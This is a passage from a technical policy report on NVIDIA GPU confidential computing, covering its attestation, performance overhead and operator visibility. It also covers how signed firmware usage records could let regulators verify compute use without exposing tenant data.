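5. A program in the virtual machine asks the GPU for attestation. It checks a chain of five certificates, from the individual chip up to NVIDIA, and asks NVIDIA whether any have been revoked. The GPU then signs a report with 64 measurements, which are short fingerprints of its firmware and settings. If these match NVIDIA's published values, the customer can mark the GPU as ready.
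6. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer that the host can read. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in protected memory. Results return the same way. Each message has a counter value, so the GPU rejects an old message that someone sends again.

The firewall matters because the GPU computes on unencrypted data. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that newer machines can skip the staging buffer and encrypt data directly on the PCIe link, but only if the processor, the GPU and any switch between them support it. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the H100's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, while Blackwell GPUs encrypt it in hardware.

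Researchers have also shown that people with physical access to a machine can defeat some protections of this kind.

The H100 generation's design allows for confidential computing on MIG instances, but in November 2025 NVIDIA still listed MIG and Multi-Process Service as unsupported with it. Gu and colleagues had no driver to test the combination. When confidential computing runs on a whole GPU, the tenant has no neighbors on the chip. If NVIDIA adds MIG support, the timing leak between instances could matter again on the H100, because encryption doesn't change how long a memory read takes.

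### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential computing slowed workloads on a server with eight B200s. They ran each workload with it on and off, using the same hardware and disks.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Language model on one GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| Language model with 229 billion weights on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
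| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large gap between the first two rows comes mostly from kernel launches and from waiting for small data transfers. Launching a kernel took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with confidential computing. In a test program with 181 launches per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the researchers recorded the whole step in advance and launched it as one unit, the slowdown fell to 4%. (The extra launch time explains only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that each step gained, so something else must contribute too.)

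Training is slower because the GPUs must encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink. If throughput fell by 10% to 13%, a 90-day run would take 10 to 13 days longer. But the largest runs also exchange data between servers, which the benchmark didn't cover. According to NVIDIA's 2025 guide, the feature that lets network cards read GPU memory directly is unsupported, so those runs could slow down considerably more. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing a small slowdown, although they do report the bad results for standard software.

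For now, running inside confidential machines would noticeably slow a very large training run that a developer wanted to hide, but would barely slow a customer's inference.

### What the operator can still read

Confidential mode disables all of the GPU's performance counters in hardware, and NVIDIA's profiling tools stop working. NVIDIA also tells operators not to install its driver on the host, because a GPU controlled by the host's driver isn't available to the customer's virtual machine. The operator therefore has no NVML or DCGM readings from the host.

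The GPU's control registers reveal little more. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a test in which a host program read the H100's whole register range, about 4.2 million locations. In normal mode, 7.94% of them returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did (1,042 locations). NVIDIA hasn't published what those locations contain, so an outsider can't tell whether they include anything useful for attribution, such as power or temperature.

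Some traces remain on the host. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves the queue positions and message headers readable, so the operator can follow when commands arrive and finish. The duration of larger control transfers also depends on their size. In one test, there were 4,394 such transfers over the whole life of a virtual machine. That is probably too few to reveal much about work that launches thousands of kernels a second, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* still recommends closing these leaks.

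The operator also keeps its rental records and its network and electricity meters, which are outside the protected boundary. From the rental records, it can identify the tenant as well as before and set the same upper limit on how much compute the tenant used.

Electrical measurements are the most promising way to tell what kind of work a GPU is doing. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing didn't increase energy use and sometimes reduced it, because the GPU spent more time waiting for data. The chip performs the same arithmetic, so a current probe on its power cables should still detect training. However, the extra waiting could change the signal's timing, and neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson reported testing their methods in confidential mode. A verifier would have to make new recordings in that mode before relying on these methods.

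Under confidential computing, the tenant's own driver apparently still reports basic readings, since Asad and Grunseid mention utilization and power in this mode. The tenant can therefore see the remaining telemetry, and the operator no longer can.

### What attestation leaves out

Attestation is strong evidence of a GPU's identity because NVIDIA burns a unique key into each chip. A confidential tenant, unlike a vGPU tenant, can therefore prove which GPU it used without the operator's help.

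The GPU's measurements describe its firmware and settings, not its work. Suppose two customers rent the same model of GPU with the same firmware. One trains a model for 30 days, and the other leaves the GPU idle. Both can get reports with the same measurements, because the report contains no count of operations and nothing in it changes when training begins.

The processor's attestation adds a little more information because it covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. If that software could run only one approved inference program and couldn't load anything else later, the attestation would be good evidence of what kind of work the machine does, though it still wouldn't show how much the machine computed. Monfared and colleagues are therefore slightly too pessimistic when they treat attestation as uninformative about use. But few customers would accept such a restricted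 machine, and an ordinary one comes with general-purpose tools that can train a model as easily as run one.

Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. An operator with undeclared GPUs in another building can produce perfect reports for the declared ones.

### Confidentiality against evidence

Tenants have good reasons to want this protection. A company may have spent heavily on the weights it loads onto a rented GPU, and its users' prompts can include medical or financial details. Nertney and Mandakolathur cite European and American privacy laws as a reason to buy confidential hardware. Tenants cannot check whether an operator keeps its promise not to look at their data, but they can at least use attestation to check the hardware.

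Verifiers have equally good reasons to need evidence. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to check customers' claims about their training runs, which a provider can't do well without activity readings. A customer who wanted to hide training from its provider could buy a confidential machine, a legitimate product with many innocent buyers.

Usage readings can reveal private information even when they contain no code, data or weights. Rahman and Tajdari call their classifier privacy-preserving because its nine readings contain none of these, but that is a narrow idea of privacy. The delays between MIG instances contain none of them either, yet they revealed a neighbor's model and the length of its answers. Readings taken once a second reveal much less, but memory use still gives a rough idea of a model's size, and activity over a day shows how busy a company's service is, both of which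 a competitor would like to know.

The conflict is strongest over detailed traces, because the patterns that identify training can also identify other things, and much weaker over totals. Recording nine readings once a second produces about 23 million numbers per GPU in a 30-day month, but a regulator who only wants to know whether a customer exceeded 10^26 operations needs one number for all of the customer's GPUs together.

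### Records that could serve both aims

Rahman and Tajdari set out what a trustworthy monitoring system would need when the suspect controls the machine:

- a protected reading path, so that nobody can change a value between the GPU's sensors and the monitor;
- a signature on each set of readings from a key inside the hardware, tied to a fresh number from the verifier so that the operator can't replay old readings;
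- attestation of the monitor itself, so that nobody can replace it with one that labels everything as inference.

Rahman and Tajdari call these hardware-enabled mechanisms, a general term for features built into chips or their firmware that help verify or enforce rules about how the chips are used. They proposed these mechanisms but didn't build them.

Confidential computing already provides some of what a verifier needs. The GPU has signing keys and checks its own firmware, and its replies to the driver are encrypted, so the operator can't rewrite them in transit. The operator might still be able to make commands repeat or disappear by changing the unprotected queue positions, and it can always switch the machine off. A verifier would therefore have to require the operator to explain any missing records.

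NVIDIA designed confidential computing to protect a tenant from the operator, and it gives the tenant full control of the virtual machine. If the tenant is the suspect, a monitor in that machine is trustworthy only if the tenant can't alter it after launch. Counting compute use in the GPU's firmware would be safer.

The firmware could sign one short record per hour for each MIG instance. The record could list the instance, the start and end times, a sequence number, and the tensor-core operations in each number format. Counting operations directly would avoid the errors that come from assuming a clock speed or number format. The sequence number would expose missing hours. At 200 bytes per record, seven instances would produce about one megabyte a month. The operator would add the customer's account name, which is not available to the GPU.

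Such a record could help detect covert repurposing. If a GPU performs 10^21 operations in a month while serving a model with 7 billion weights, at 14 billion operations per token, it should have processed about 70 billion tokens. If the operator declares only 20 billion, roughly 7 × 10^20 operations are unaccounted for. The operator could inflate the token count, so the verifier would want to compare it with something like customers' bills. These checks would not require either side to disclose prompts, weights or second-by-second traces.

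Totals don't work as well for small violations, because a short training run could fall within the uncertainty about how many operations each token takes. To catch it, the monitor could run a classifier inside the protected area and release only the number of suspicious windows. Honest customers would also have some suspicious windows, about 88 a day per GPU at the published error rate, so the verifier would have to look for unusual counts.

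Those errors are a stronger objection to automatic enforcement. Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining their classifier with proposed hardware that limits the performance of particular applications. A system that slowed a GPU after every alarm would interrupt many honest customers each day.

A verifier should also compare the signed records with a measurement from outside the chip. Rahman and Tajdari checked the GPU's reported power on one desktop computer against readings from an ordinary smart plug for 49 workloads. In a data center, a power meter could help reveal a GPU that reports no work while drawing full power, but it would give little information about what the work was.

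All of these designs depend on the chip's maker. In NVIDIA's system, the chain of certificates ends with NVIDIA, so whoever trusts a signed record also trusts the company's keys and firmware. A regulator in the United States might accept that, but a rival government would probably want an independent way to inspect the chips.

The table gives the status of each design based on NVIDIA's 2025 documents and the research published in 2026.

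| Design | Status | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Signed proof of a GPU's identity and firmware | On sale | Any record of use |
| Activity counters for each MIG instance | On sale | A signature, and availability in confidential mode |
| Classifier for training based on nine readings | Research prototype | Protection against false readings |
| Current probe on the GPU's power cables | Research prototype | A way to separate tenants |
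| Protected reading path, signed readings and attested monitor | Proposal | A working implementation |
| Signed hourly totals for each instance | Possible extension of that proposal | A working implementation, and a customer's name that the verifier can trust |
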